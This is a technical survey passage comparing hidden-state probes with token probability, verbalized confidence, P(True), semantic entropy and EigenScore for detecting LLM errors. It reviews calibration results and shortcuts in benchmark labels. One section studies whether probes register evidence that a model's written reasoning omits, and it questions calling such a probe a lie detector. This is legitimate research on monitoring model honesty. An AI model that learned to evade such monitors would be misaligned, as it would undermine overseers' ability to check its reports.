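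They did not recalibrate the probabilities, arguing that this way of choosing a version already gives calibrated ones. The argument is reasonable, because overconfidence raises a probe's cross-entropy on held-out data. But the method only picks the best version produced during training, which may still be overconfident.

The forecaster was trained on the same questions that supplied the probes' labels. If it is more accurate on those questions than on new ones, the share of correct answers in the probes' training data was too high, and the probes' probabilities on new questions will be too high. The good test results below suggest that any such bias was small for the probe that Sarfati and colleagues chose.

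### Most of the signal comes before the reasoning

The probes ranked answers best at layers 18 to 24, a relative depth of 0.50 to 0.67, which is close to the mid-layer peak in most of the models discussed earlier. AUROC improved as the probes read more of the reasoning, but at the best layers the gain was very small. Probes that read only the prompt already reached about 0.76, compared with 0.756 for the covariance probe that Sarfati and colleagues selected for their main comparison, which reads late in the output.

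All ten answers to a question share the same prompt, so a probe that stops there must give them all the same score. Its AUROC of 0.76 comes entirely from telling questions apart. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, separate the model's chance of answering a question correctly from the correctness of one particular answer. Let $\mu$ be the share of correct answers the model would give to a question if asked many times, $s$ the probability from the probe, and $y$ the outcome for one answer. For a score that depends only on the question,

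$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-y)^2\bigr]=(s-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu)$$

The term $(s-\mu)^2$ is the squared error in the probe's estimate of how often the model answers the question correctly. The term $\mu(1-\mu)$ arises because the model's answers to the same question vary in correctness, and no probe given only the question can reduce it. If the model is right 40% of the time on a question, even the ideal score of 0.4 has an expected squared error of 0.24.

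A probe applied to the reasoning could reduce that error by detecting which of the ten attempts went wrong. Since AUROC hardly rises, the late probe probably also relies mostly on differences between questions. Comparing only answers to the same question, as Xi and colleagues did for factual questions, would test this.

The forecaster is far more accurate when the news articles mention the correct answer, but a probe that predicts accuracy can't be detecting only this. Suppose a tenth of the prompts contain the answer, and the model is right 90% of the time on those and 30% of the time on the rest. A probe that detected only the presence of the answer would flag 25% of correct forecasts and 1.6% of incorrect ones, for an AUROC of 0.62. The rest of the signal must come from other differences between questions, such as how predictable the event is or how much relevant information the model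 has.

A separate experiment on the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B suggests why so much is readable early. Sarfati and colleagues made this model answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning section. On 67% of the test questions, the immediate answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning. Its stated confidence was almost the same with or without reasoning (rank correlation of 0.90 across questions). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

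The study also measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible answers before reasoning. After reasoning, the model was right about 56% of the time on the third of questions with the least spread and 13% of the time on the third with the most. Using a simple classifier based on such measures to decide when to skip reasoning cut generated tokens by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. These results concern a different model and use its output probabilities rather than a hidden-state probe, but they are consistent with the finding that much of a forecast is determined by the end of the prompt.

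### What the layer grids show about calibration

Sarfati and colleagues plot AUROC and the Brier score for every layer and position. They leave out ECE because it can be very low even for a probe that performs near chance.

The Brier score is lowest in roughly the same middle layers where AUROC is highest, so these layers give the best probabilities overall. This doesn't show that calibration in the narrow sense improves there, because better discrimination alone lowers the score. Plotting reliability and resolution separately would show how each changes with depth.

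Calibration depended strongly on the pooling method. Attention probes ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes ranked them at least as well and were far better calibrated, so Sarfati and colleagues chose a covariance probe at layer 21.

The paper computes the grids on the 302 test questions and cites the best result in the covariance grid, layer 21 at the end of the reasoning, as a reason for choosing covariance pooling. It uses the held-out training questions to choose when to stop training each probe, but does not indicate that they were also used to choose the layer. The main result therefore has the selection problem described earlier, with more options to choose from.

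A rough calculation suggests how much this matters. Suppose that all the probes at layers 18 to 24 and the three latest positions are equally good, which makes 63 probes across the three pooling methods. The highest of 63 independent scores is on average about 2.3 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.9 between probes, the inflation is

$$2.3\times0.02\times\sqrt{1-0.9}\approx0.015$$

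The true AUROC might then be closer to 0.74 than 0.76. The mid-layer peak would remain, since it is broad, but there is little reason to treat layer 21 as special, because layers 20 and 22 might well score higher on another set of questions.

### Comparison with the model's stated confidence

The layer-21 probe and the model's stated confidence ranked the test answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. Only the probe was selected on the test set, so a fairer comparison might put stated confidence slightly ahead.

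Their calibration differed much more. The table shows ECE on the test set and on questions from two news sources whose topics and format differ from those of the training data.

| Questions | Probe | Verbalized confidence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight test | 0.044 | 0.093 | 53% |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 | 28% |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 | 21% |

The model's stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 but much too high above it. Answers with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time. The probe's probabilities stayed close to the observed frequencies over the whole range.

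Chance could account for much of the probe's remaining error. The calculation used for 200 answers in the previous section gives an ECE of about 0.018 for a perfectly calibrated probe with evenly spread predictions on 3,020 independent answers. If all ten answers to a question were always right or wrong together, there would in effect be only 302 answers, and the ECE would be 0.057. The expected ECE for a perfectly calibrated probe is somewhere between these two values, so the probe's 0.044 may be close to it. An ECE of 0.093 is harder to explain by chance.

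The probe's advantage was smaller on the other two sources. On the Al Jazeera questions, the probe's ECE was 0.140, worse than that of stated confidence on the original test set. Stated confidence also ranked the Al Jazeera answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.587. A probe can therefore remain better calibrated than stated confidence and still be too unreliable to use without new labels.

The comparison also gives the probe an advantage unrelated to hidden states. The probe was trained on tens of thousands of labelled forecasts, while Sarfati and colleagues used the stated confidence without adjusting it. A correction fitted to the same labels could replace a stated confidence of 0.93 with about 0.70, and 0.75 with about 0.44. This would remove much of the error without changing how those answers rank by confidence.

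Yang and colleagues tested such a correction on Qwen3-8B, the model Eternis used to make its forecaster. They asked the model how likely it was to answer each question correctly, then estimated its actual accuracy from 100 answers per question. Their Brier scores measure the squared difference between these two numbers, which corresponds to the $(s-\mu)^2$ term above.

| Qwen3-8B, Brier score | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | MATH | GPQA |
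|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.246 | 0.467 | 0.098 | 0.272 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.166 | 0.027 | 0.082 | 0.135 |
| Linear probe | 0.116 | 0.031 | 0.047 | 0.157 |

The correction helped on all four datasets. It helped most on the hard factual questions of SimpleQA, where stated confidence then scored slightly better than the probe. The probe scored better on five of the seven datasets that Yang and colleagues used. Labels alone can't explain that advantage, because both methods used them.

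In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Platt scaling also generally gave confidence scores based on the model's output a lower ECE than hidden-state probes, although the linear probe still had the best Brier score. Training on labels may therefore explain much of the ECE gap in the forecasting study. Stated confidence and the probe ranked forecasts equally well there, so recalibrated stated confidence could come close to the probe. Only a direct test on these forecasts would show whether the probe kept any advantage.

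### Two models without forecasting training

Sarfati and colleagues repeated the test on GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, two general-purpose models that had no special training on these questions. For each model, they trained probes on 11,835 answers to 3,945 questions, used another 1,930 answers for validation, and tested on 2,960. The probes read the prompt and the reasoning but not the final answer. Sarfati and colleagues used the validation data to choose layers and pooling methods, so these results don't have the selection problem of the main experiment.

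| | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Mean pooling, layer 28 | Attention pooling, layer 18 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.768 | 0.783 |
| AUROC, verbalized confidence | 0.669 | 0.691 |
| ECE, probe | 0.054 | 0.102 |
| ECE, verbalized confidence | 0.287 | 0.255 |

Both probes ranked the answers better than the GLM models' stated confidence did, and their calibration error was much lower. The results differ from those for the Eternis model mainly because the ECE of stated confidence was about three times as high in the GLM models. A probe is more useful when the model has not learned to state sensible probabilities. As before, neither the probes nor the stated confidence was recalibrated.

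Reasoning text can leak information that a probe is supposed to find in the hidden states. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer before the final answer section, and GLM-4.5-Air sometimes wrote down its probability in the middle of its reasoning. A probe that picked up this number and adjusted it to fit the labels would be recalibrating the model's stated confidence.

To check for this, Sarfati and colleagues repeated the ranking comparison without the affected answers. For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 answers had no drafted answer and a usable stated probability. The probe's AUROC was higher by 0.055, but the 95% interval ran from −0.006 to 0.111, so its advantage is uncertain. For GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 answers remained, and the advantage was 0.110, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149. They applied these controls only to ranking, so the ECEs in the table come from the full test sets.

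Other controls ruled out some simpler explanations. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed near chance, and reasoning length did not explain the result for GLM-4.5-Air. In that model, layers 18 to 23 performed best and similarly well, so the exact choice of layer again mattered little.

### A test on mathematics

The mathematics experiment compared probes with stronger alternatives, including recalibrated ones. Sarfati and colleagues used the original Qwen3-8B and a version they trained with DCPO, which trains a model's reasoning and its stated confidence separately so that improving accuracy doesn't worsen calibration.

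The probes were trained on 3,999 problems from the MATH dataset and tested on 145 problems from the AIME and AMC competitions, with four attempts at each. They read only the last hidden state before the model's boxed answer. The probes performed best on validation data at layer 18 for the original model and layer 21 for the DCPO version, relative depths of 0.50 and 0.58.

| | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best alternative | ECE, probe | ECE, best alternative |
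|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| DCPO version | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

The best alternative to the probe for ranking was the probability the model gave to the words of its own response. For the original model, the best-calibrated alternative was this probability after isotonic regression. Sarfati and colleagues did not ask the original model to state its confidence, so stated confidence was not among the alternatives. For the DCPO version, stated confidence after isotonic regression had a lower ECE than the probe.

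The size of that last difference is unclear. The two ECEs differ by 0.018, but the study's table gives the difference as 0.040, with an interval from 0.009 to 0.074. Both figures favour stated confidence. On MATH-500, a set of problems more like the training data, recalibrated stated confidence could also beat the probes on ECE.

The probes were still clearly better at ranking in both models, so they would be the better choice for finding the attempts most likely to be wrong, even in a model trained to state good probabilities. A user who needs the probabilities themselves would have to compare both methods on their own task. The DCPO version's training data overlapped with the probe's, so its results may not carry over to a model trained on other problems.

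### When the evidence changes but the reasoning does not

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether a probe responds to evidence that the model's written reasoning does not reflect. They removed one news article at a time from 354 forecasting prompts, which gave 1,303 comparisons. The stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 of them, but in 107 of those, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs on the same prompt. An attention probe at layer 20 moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107 cases. Across these comparisons and 489 others that added a misleading article, the size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the shift in stated probability. The correlation for changes in the reasoning text was 0.215, for the removals alone. The test does not establish that the probe is a lie detector,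 as Sarfati and colleagues call it, because an omission from the reasoning need not be a lie, and the probe and the stated probability should often move together since both estimate whether the forecast is right.

### How far covariance pooling's advantage extends

The evidence that covariance pooling gives better-calibrated probabilities comes only from the Eternis model. On GLM-4.7-Flash, Sarfati and colleagues chose mean pooling as the practical option, but a covariance probe at layer 26 had the highest AUROC (0.790 against 0.768), so pooling feature combinations may help with ranking on that model. On GLM-4.5-Air, a linear probe at layer 24 had the lowest ECE, 0.097, barely below the attention probe's 0.102. The mathematics experiment used only last-token probes, and Goodfire's original DNA tests did not measure calibration.

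It is also unclear why attention probes were overconfident on the Eternis model. Goodfire warns that complicated attention-based pooling can overfit when labels are scarce. But a covariance probe has far more parameters than an attention probe, so if only parameter count mattered, covariance probes would be the more overconfident ones. Perhaps attention probes put most of their weight on a few tokens, which would make their scores vary more than an average over the whole text.

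Temperature scaling can often correct this kind of overconfidence. If it worked on the attention probes, which already ranked answers well, most of covariance pooling's advantage could disappear. Sarfati and colleagues had about 5,000 held-out training questions they could use to fit the correction.

The experiment also doesn't establish that the benefit comes from features occurring together. The grid includes mean pooling, so it can show whether covariance pooling does better than a plain average. But the covariance probes don't subtract each text's mean, so single features may still account for some of their score.

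The main experiment reports one random seed. Subhnil and colleagues found that ECE varied by about 0.01 between training runs. Variation that large would not erase the 0.049 gap between the probe and raw stated confidence, but it could easily change the ranking of layers or of closely matched probes.

Researchers from Goodfire and Eternis wrote the study, and both organisations also have an interest in its result because Goodfire introduced covariance pooling and Eternis made the forecaster. Silico, Goodfire's AI research agent, ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the designs, code and findings. An outside replication would be most useful if it trained each probe from several seeds, chose the layer on validation data, and recalibrated every method, including stated confidence, on the same labels.

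## Probes compared with other measures of truthfulness

In the forecasting study, the model's stated confidence ranked forecasts as well as a trained probe did. In other studies, the reported AUROC of probes ranges from more than 0.4 above that of simpler measures to 0.1 below it. Much of this range comes from how the tests were designed, especially whether the model had generated the answers itself.

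### Measures that use a single answer

The cheapest measure is the probability the model gave to the words of an answer. Multiplying the probabilities of all $T$ tokens would penalize long answers, so researchers usually take the geometric mean:

$$\text{confidence}=\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Bigr)^{1/T}$$

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.36, and the answer's confidence is the cube root of that product, 0.71. Perplexity, another common measure, is 1 divided by the confidence.

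Token entropy uses the whole distribution over possible next tokens, not just the probability of the chosen one. It is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one token and 0.69 when the probability is split evenly between two. Both entropy and the chosen token's probability reflect uncertainty about wording as well as uncertainty about facts. For example, a model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", even though both give the same answer.

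A model computes token probabilities as it writes, so using them takes no extra computation. Verbalized confidence requires a few more tokens but no access to the model's internals. Cho and colleagues, for example, ask the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10 after it answers.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, also involves asking the model about an answer. The prompt contains the question, a proposed answer and a request to say whether that answer is correct. The score is the probability the model gives to "True" (or "Yes") as the next word. Computing it takes one forward pass and doesn't use the model's written reply.

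P(True) is closely related to a linear probe. If $h$ is the final hidden state after normalization, and $u_{\text{True}}$ and $u_{\text{False}}$ are the unembedding matrix's rows for the two words, then in most models

$$\log\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{False})}=(u_{\text{True}}-u_{\text{False}})\cdot h$$

The logit a model assigns to a token is a linear score of the last layer's hidden state. Its weights are learned during the model's own training, while a probe's are fitted to a researcher's labels.

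### Measures that use several answers

A model that is guessing will often give different answers when asked again. The simplest way to use this is to sample $K$ answers and take the share that match the most common one. If three of five answers are "1912", the agreement is 0.6. Exact matching works for dates and names but fails for sentences, which rarely repeat word for word.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, groups the answers by meaning first. A second language model judges whether one answer follows from another, and two answers belong to the same group if each follows from the other. With $p_c$ for the share of answers in group $c$,

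$$\text{SE}=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

Suppose the five answers are "Paris", "It's Paris", "Paris, France", "Lyon" and "Lyon". They form two groups with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.67. Treating every distinct wording as a different answer would give 1.33. Five different wordings of "Paris" would have a semantic entropy of 0. Besides the extra answers, the method needs up to $K(K-1)$ judgements of whether one answer follows from another, or 20 for five answers.

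### EigenScore

EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues introduced with INSIDE, uses the covariance of hidden states across the sampled answers, so it needs no second model to compare meanings. In the version that Aiersilan uses, the researcher takes the last token's hidden state from each of $K$ answers and stacks these states into a table with $K$ rows and $D$ columns. Subtracting the average row gives $X$, and the score is

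$$\text{EigenScore}=\log\det\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{D}XX^\top+\alpha I\Bigr)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log(\lambda_k+\alpha)$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is an eigenvalue of $XX^\top/D$ and measures how widely the answers spread along one direction. This matrix is only $K$-by-$K$, but it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the $D$-by-$D$ matrix $X^\top X/D$. The constant $\alpha$ is 0.001 here and has the same role as in SIVR.

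With three answers and hidden states of two entries, the score works out as follows.

| Hidden states of the three answers | Eigenvalues | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | −20.7 |
| (0, 0), (0, 0), (3, 0) | 3, 0, 0 | −12.7 |
| (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) | 4.5, 1.5, 0 | −5.0 |

A higher score means more disagreement. Subtracting the average removes one dimension, so one eigenvalue is always zero and adds the same constant to every score. The score rises much more when answers differ in a new direction than when they move farther apart in the same direction. Moving the odd answer in the second row from (3, 0) to (6, 0) raises the score by only 1.4, while the third row, where all three answers differ, scores 7.7 higher. The first row has the lowest possible score whether the repeated answer is right or wrong.

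### Semantic entropy probes

Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, require repeated sampling only during training. The researcher samples several answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and labels the entropy high or low by a cut-off. A linear probe then learns to predict this label from a hidden state. For a new question, the probe needs only one forward pass and no extra sampled answers.

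Training a probe on semantic entropy doesn't require correct answers, so researchers can use questions whose answers nobody has graded. But the probe learns to predict the model's uncertainty, so it should miss errors that the model makes consistently. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate correct from incorrect answers, while probes trained on correctness labels succeeded.

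Lee and colleagues list a semantic entropy probe with an AUROC of 0.921 on instruction-tuned models. They write that the original method can't be compared directly with theirs because of its setting, and they group the probe with the last-layer probes. The figure is therefore probably for a last-layer probe trained on correctness labels.

### What each measure costs

| Measure | Training labels | Access needed | Extra computation per answer |
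|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | None | Token probabilities | None |
| Verbalized confidence | None | Text | A few tokens |
| P(True) | None | Token probabilities | One forward pass |
| Agreement between samples | None | Text | $K$ generations |
| Semantic entropy | None | Text | $K$ generations, up to $K(K-1)$ comparisons |
| EigenScore | None | Hidden states | $K$ generations |
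| Semantic entropy probe | Entropy of sampled answers | Hidden states | Almost none |
| Supervised probe | Correctness | Hidden states | Almost none |

The last two rows assume the hidden states are already available from when the model wrote or read the answer. Even with a label-free measure, a user still needs some labelled answers to get calibrated probabilities or a cut-off with a known error rate.

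### Why sampling fails on paired examples

Aiersilan compared linear probes with three sampling measures on supplied answers, using three quantized models and four datasets.

| Measure | AUROC over the 12 combinations |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.904–1.000 |
| EigenScore, ten samples | 0.433–0.529 |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings, five samples | 0.425–0.541 |
| Exact-match agreement, five samples | 0.467–0.505 |

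The probe's score depends on the supplied answer, while sampling measures depend only on the question. The sampling measures therefore cannot separate true answers from false ones when each of $n$ questions appears once with a true answer and once with a false one, because question $i$ gets the same score $s_i$ both times. AUROC compares every true answer with every false one. For two different questions $i$ and $j$, the true answer to $i$ scores higher than the false answer to $j$ exactly when the true answer to $j$ scores lower than the false answer to $i$, so these two comparisons cancel. The two answers to the same question always tie. The AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, even if the score perfectly predicts which questions the model would get wrong.

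The measured AUROCs differ from 0.5 by about as much as we would expect by chance, since an AUROC on 400 items has a standard error of about 0.03. Exact matching also gave almost every question the same score, because continuations of up to 64 tokens are rarely identical.

Aiersilan gives the same explanation and expects sampling methods to do better when the model writes the answers. The experiment doesn't show whether EigenScore or agreement can detect a model's own errors.

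One label-free measure in the study, attention entropy, does use the supplied answer. It measures how widely the last token's attention spreads over the text before it. On HaluEval-QA, where the prompt includes a passage with the evidence, its AUROC at the first layer was 0.866 to 0.941. On the other three datasets, its AUROC at the best of three layers was between 0.489 and 0.774. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant part of the passage when the passage supports the answer. The first-layer signal could also come from a surface difference such as answer length, a benchmark artifact that the next section covers.

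### A wider comparison on supplied answers

Lee and colleagues tested more methods, also on paired examples. Their AUROCs are averages over three base models.

| Method | Correctness labels | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | No | 0.576 | 0.476 | 0.536 | 0.529 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.594 | 0.445 | 0.560 | 0.533 |
| INSIDE | No | 0.559 | 0.594 | 0.542 | 0.565 |
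| Verbalized confidence | No | 0.618 | 0.768 | 0.541 | 0.642 |
| P(True) | No | 0.621 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.660 |
| ICR Probe | Yes | 0.567 | 0.628 | 0.540 | 0.578 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.908 | 0.930 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | Yes | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

The training-free methods average between 0.500 and 0.660, while most supervised probes exceed 0.90. ICR Probe, a supervised method that tracks changes from layer to layer, averages only 0.578. Lee and colleagues note that ICR Probe, like several other methods in their comparison, was designed for model-generated answers, so its low score here does not contradict its published results.

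Some of the low scores are weak evidence about the methods themselves. LLM-Check, a training-free method, has an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on all three datasets, which is the result it would get by giving every example the same score. When Cho and colleagues ran LLM-Check on GPT-2-Large at eight layers, its AUROC ranged from 0.513 to 0.528. Those values are also close to chance, but the constant 0.500 may reflect an implementation problem.

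P(True) and verbalized confidence suit this test better than sampling because the model judges the supplied answer directly. Both did fairly well on HaluEval. But both need the model to respond sensibly to a question about an answer, and base models aren't trained to follow requests. Lee and colleagues' results for instruction-tuned models include neither measure, so the gap between 0.660 and 0.952 may overstate how much labels add in the models people use.

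### Where P(True) matches a supervised probe

Cho and colleagues did test P(True) on instruction-tuned models. On TruthfulQA, supervised probes were far ahead of every measure that uses the model's output.

| TruthfulQA, AUROC | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
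| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

On three datasets with more ordinary content, P(True) did about as well as a supervised method that compares a hidden state's distances from the average correct and incorrect states. With Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on science questions, everyday reasoning questions and Wikipedia claims, and the supervised method scored 0.91 to 0.97. P(True) scored 0.48 on TruthfulQA in this comparison and 0.64 in the first, both far below the probe's score.

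TruthfulQA is a special case because models learn its misconceptions from human text and repeat them confidently. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, out of a maximum of 1.61 with five samples. The model therefore nearly always gave answers with the same meaning, whether they were right or wrong.

A probe trained on TruthfulQA labels can succeed if the hidden states distinguish a misconception as false even when the model outputs it, or if the probe learns features typical of misconceptions. In either case, a large lead on TruthfulQA is a poor predictor of performance on other questions. The tie on the other datasets comes from a single model, but it is informative because both methods were tested on the same answers and only one needed labels.

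### Short answers that the model wrote

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with token probability on seven models' own answers to 500 TriviaQA questions. The models ranged from the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The probe used the hidden state at one of five positions, from the end of the prompt to the fourth position of the answer. The token-probability score was the length-normalized probability of the whole answer.

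| Model | Correct answers | AUROC, probe | AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better than the probe in the five larger models, even though the probe's figure is its best from five positions. The gaps are 0.101 and 0.081 in the two largest models. The other three are at most 0.043, which could be due to chance with only 500 questions. The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, which doesn't match the results table.

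Several choices limited the probe's performance. Five hundred answers are few for a probe, and for Pythia-160M only about 48 of them were correct. The probe used only the start of each answer, while confidence covered all of it. Roy and colleagues also reduced the hidden states to the 97 to 184 directions with the most variance, which can discard directions that matter for truth. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, keeping only the top 100 lowered AUROC from 0.952 to 0.929. A similar drop here would explain only part of a gap of 0.1.

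The grading may have favoured confidence, as word-overlap grading did in *The Illusion of Progress*. Roy and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference after minor clean-up, so a correct answer in a full sentence counted as wrong. Repeating the experiment with a model grading the answers would show how much of confidence's lead remains.

Steering the model along the probe's direction corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the seven models.

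### Predicting an error before the answer

Roy and colleagues argue that a probe's real advantage is that it can flag a question before the model has written anything. At the end of the prompt, their probes had AUROCs of 0.603 to 0.663 in the four largest models. Token probability for the whole answer isn't available at that point, but the entropy of the first answer token is, because the same forward pass computes that token's distribution.

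Sadeghi and Becker made this comparison on 4,000 PopQA questions, using their probes that predict whether any of a model's six answers will be correct. Each model answered each question once by always choosing the most likely token and five times by sampling, and was allowed to answer "I don't know".

Among wrong answers, the probe did better than first-token entropy in Llama and Gemma at separating questions the model sometimes answered correctly from those it never did. The probe did better in all three models when the comparison also included questions the model declined to answer. The evidence on wrong answers is limited, because only 33 to 71 errors per model had a correct answer among the samples. The wider result has a simpler explanation, because the model declined to answer 68% to 92% of the questions it never answered correctly, and a probe can do well by predicting when the model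 will decline.

The probe was no better than entropy at separating uncertain errors from confident ones. Sadeghi and Becker called an error uncertain if at most two of the five samples repeated it, and confident if at least four did. Entropy suits this task because, like the labels, it reflects how widely the model spreads its probability. The probe had learned a different distinction, so a probe trained on these labels might do better.

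They also used each measure to choose questions on which to steer the model towards "I don't know". Compared with steering every question, the goal was to keep at least 80% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors and at most half of the abstentions on questions the model had answered correctly. The probe met this goal only in Qwen, and entropy only in Llama. In Gemma, steering every question replaced only five correct answers with abstentions, so that comparison depends on one or two questions. Entropy needs no labels, which is a reason to prefer it when the two measures perform equally well.

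### Long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong, so a single score for the whole text is of little use. Han, Band and colleagues (2025) scored each claim separately in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*. They used GPT-4o-mini to split the text into short, self-contained claims. A language model then processed each claim in isolation, and a probe scored the hidden state of the claim's last token.

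Labels came from automatic fact-checkers that look up each claim in Wikipedia or on the web. The web-based checker cost about $6.60 per 1,000 claims. At that price, labeling the largest training set of 4,469 claims would cost about $30.

The design avoids one common advantage for probes. Han and colleagues trained on claims about a range of topics and tested on biographies, so the probe had no labels from the test domain. AUROC rose with model size:

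| Llama model | 3B | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.726 | 0.736 | 0.745 | 0.758 |

The probes did better than semantic entropy, P(True) and a method in which the model checks its own claims, and about as well as graph-based methods. Graph-based methods sample several long answers and score a claim by how it connects to them. The simplest counts the samples that contain the claim. With the 405-billion-parameter model, the probe used about a hundredth of the computation of a graph-based method with ten samples.

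The comparison with semantic entropy is less certain. Semantic entropy takes so much computation on long answers that Han and colleagues ran it on only a fifth of the test claims. It also works indirectly, by having GPT-4o-mini write questions that the claim would answer and then sampling replies to them. This suits a claim about someone's birthplace better than one about their influence. All the methods, including the probe, depend on GPT-4o-mini to split up the text.

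A probe can use one model's hidden states to assess claims written by another model. A probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached an AUROC of 0.767 on claims by the 405-billion-parameter model, about the same as a probe on the larger model itself. On text by GPT-4o-mini, whose hidden states are not public, AUROC ranged from 0.625 with the smallest probed model to 0.708 with the largest. Users of a closed model can therefore use a probe on another model, but it measures how the probed model represents the claim, not how uncertain the closed model was.

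Han and colleagues call their probes well calibrated because accuracy rises when they discard the claims with the lowest scores, but this is evidence of good ranking rather than calibration.

### How much of the advantage comes from labels

Supervised probes are usually trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset, while most alternatives are not trained on it. A probe can use the dataset's labels to fit thousands of weights, but recalibrating a one-number score such as P(True) with the same labels would not improve its ranking much.

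A fairer test would also train the alternatives on labeled data, for instance by giving a small classifier token probability, entropy and P(True) as inputs. If a probe on the hidden states still did better, its advantage could not be due to the labels alone.

Probes can be trained with few labels. Cho and colleagues reduced GPT-2's hidden states to five dimensions and compared them with the averages for correct and incorrect answers. AUROC was 0.60 with five labelled answers, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. They report that 25 labels give 90% of the full-data result, but the share is closer to three quarters when measured as improvement over chance (0.5).

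The source of the labels matters more than their number. The mean difference that Lee and colleagues computed from paired examples failed on the model's own answers, whereas a label-free measure has no training data that could differ from the answers being tested. A few dozen labelled answers from the model itself are therefore more useful than thousands from a benchmark that supplies the answers.

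### When a cheaper measure is the better choice

For short answers that a model writes itself, token probability is the first measure to try. It needs no extra computation and did better than probes in the larger models that Roy and colleagues tested. For checking answers from another source, P(True) is a good starting point with an instruction-tuned model, unless the errors are likely to be common misconceptions. First-token entropy is the low-compute option for flagging a question in advance.

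Sampling makes sense when there are no labels and few questions, and mistakes matter a lot, for example because someone will act on the answers. It needs only the model's text, so it also works with closed models. None of these comparisons tests EigenScore on a model's own answers, so they give no reason to prefer it to semantic entropy or plain agreement.

A supervised probe is most useful for checking many similar texts, because the labelling is done only once, while sampling multiplies the computation needed for every answer. A probe is also the best candidate for detecting errors that a model makes confidently, since agreement between samples and stated confidence are least reliable for those errors.

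A small test on the intended task is a better basis for choosing a measure than a published average. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03. A test of that size can usually detect a gap of 0.1 between two measures but not one of 0.02. When the gap is that small, it is better to choose based on the resources each measure requires.

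## Shortcuts in the labels and transfer to new data

Supervised probes score highest when their training and test answers come from the same dataset, which is also where they can most easily rely on shortcuts. If the true and false answers differ in length, wording or origin, a probe can separate them by those differences instead of by factuality, and its performance may collapse on data built another way.

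### How a shortcut affects the score

Suppose 70% of the wrong answers in a dataset are long and 70% of the correct ones are short. A probe that detects only length has an AUROC of 0.70. On a dataset where length is unrelated to correctness, the same probe's AUROC is 0.50. If correct answers there tend to be longer, it can fall to 0.30, which is worse than chance.

Many such differences come from how people build datasets. If a chatbot writes the wrong answers and people write the correct ones, a probe can learn to recognise the chatbot's style. Servedio and colleagues note that Azaria and Mitchell's True-False statements follow fixed templates, and that some templates allow far fewer answers than others. For example, an element's standard state can only be solid, liquid or gas, but a city could be in any country.

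They also measured how much a probe benefits from implausible false statements. For each true statement, they computed how likely each possible false version was under the model, and kept only those about as likely as the true one. They then trained probes on the original statements and tested them on the new ones. At the middle layer of Llama 2-7B, average accuracy across the five topics was 0.83 on the original statements and 0.74 on the new ones. Accuracy fell only from 0.92 to 0.89 for cities, but from 0.79 to 0.58 for animals. The animal test has only 116 sentences, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

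### What the usual controls rule out

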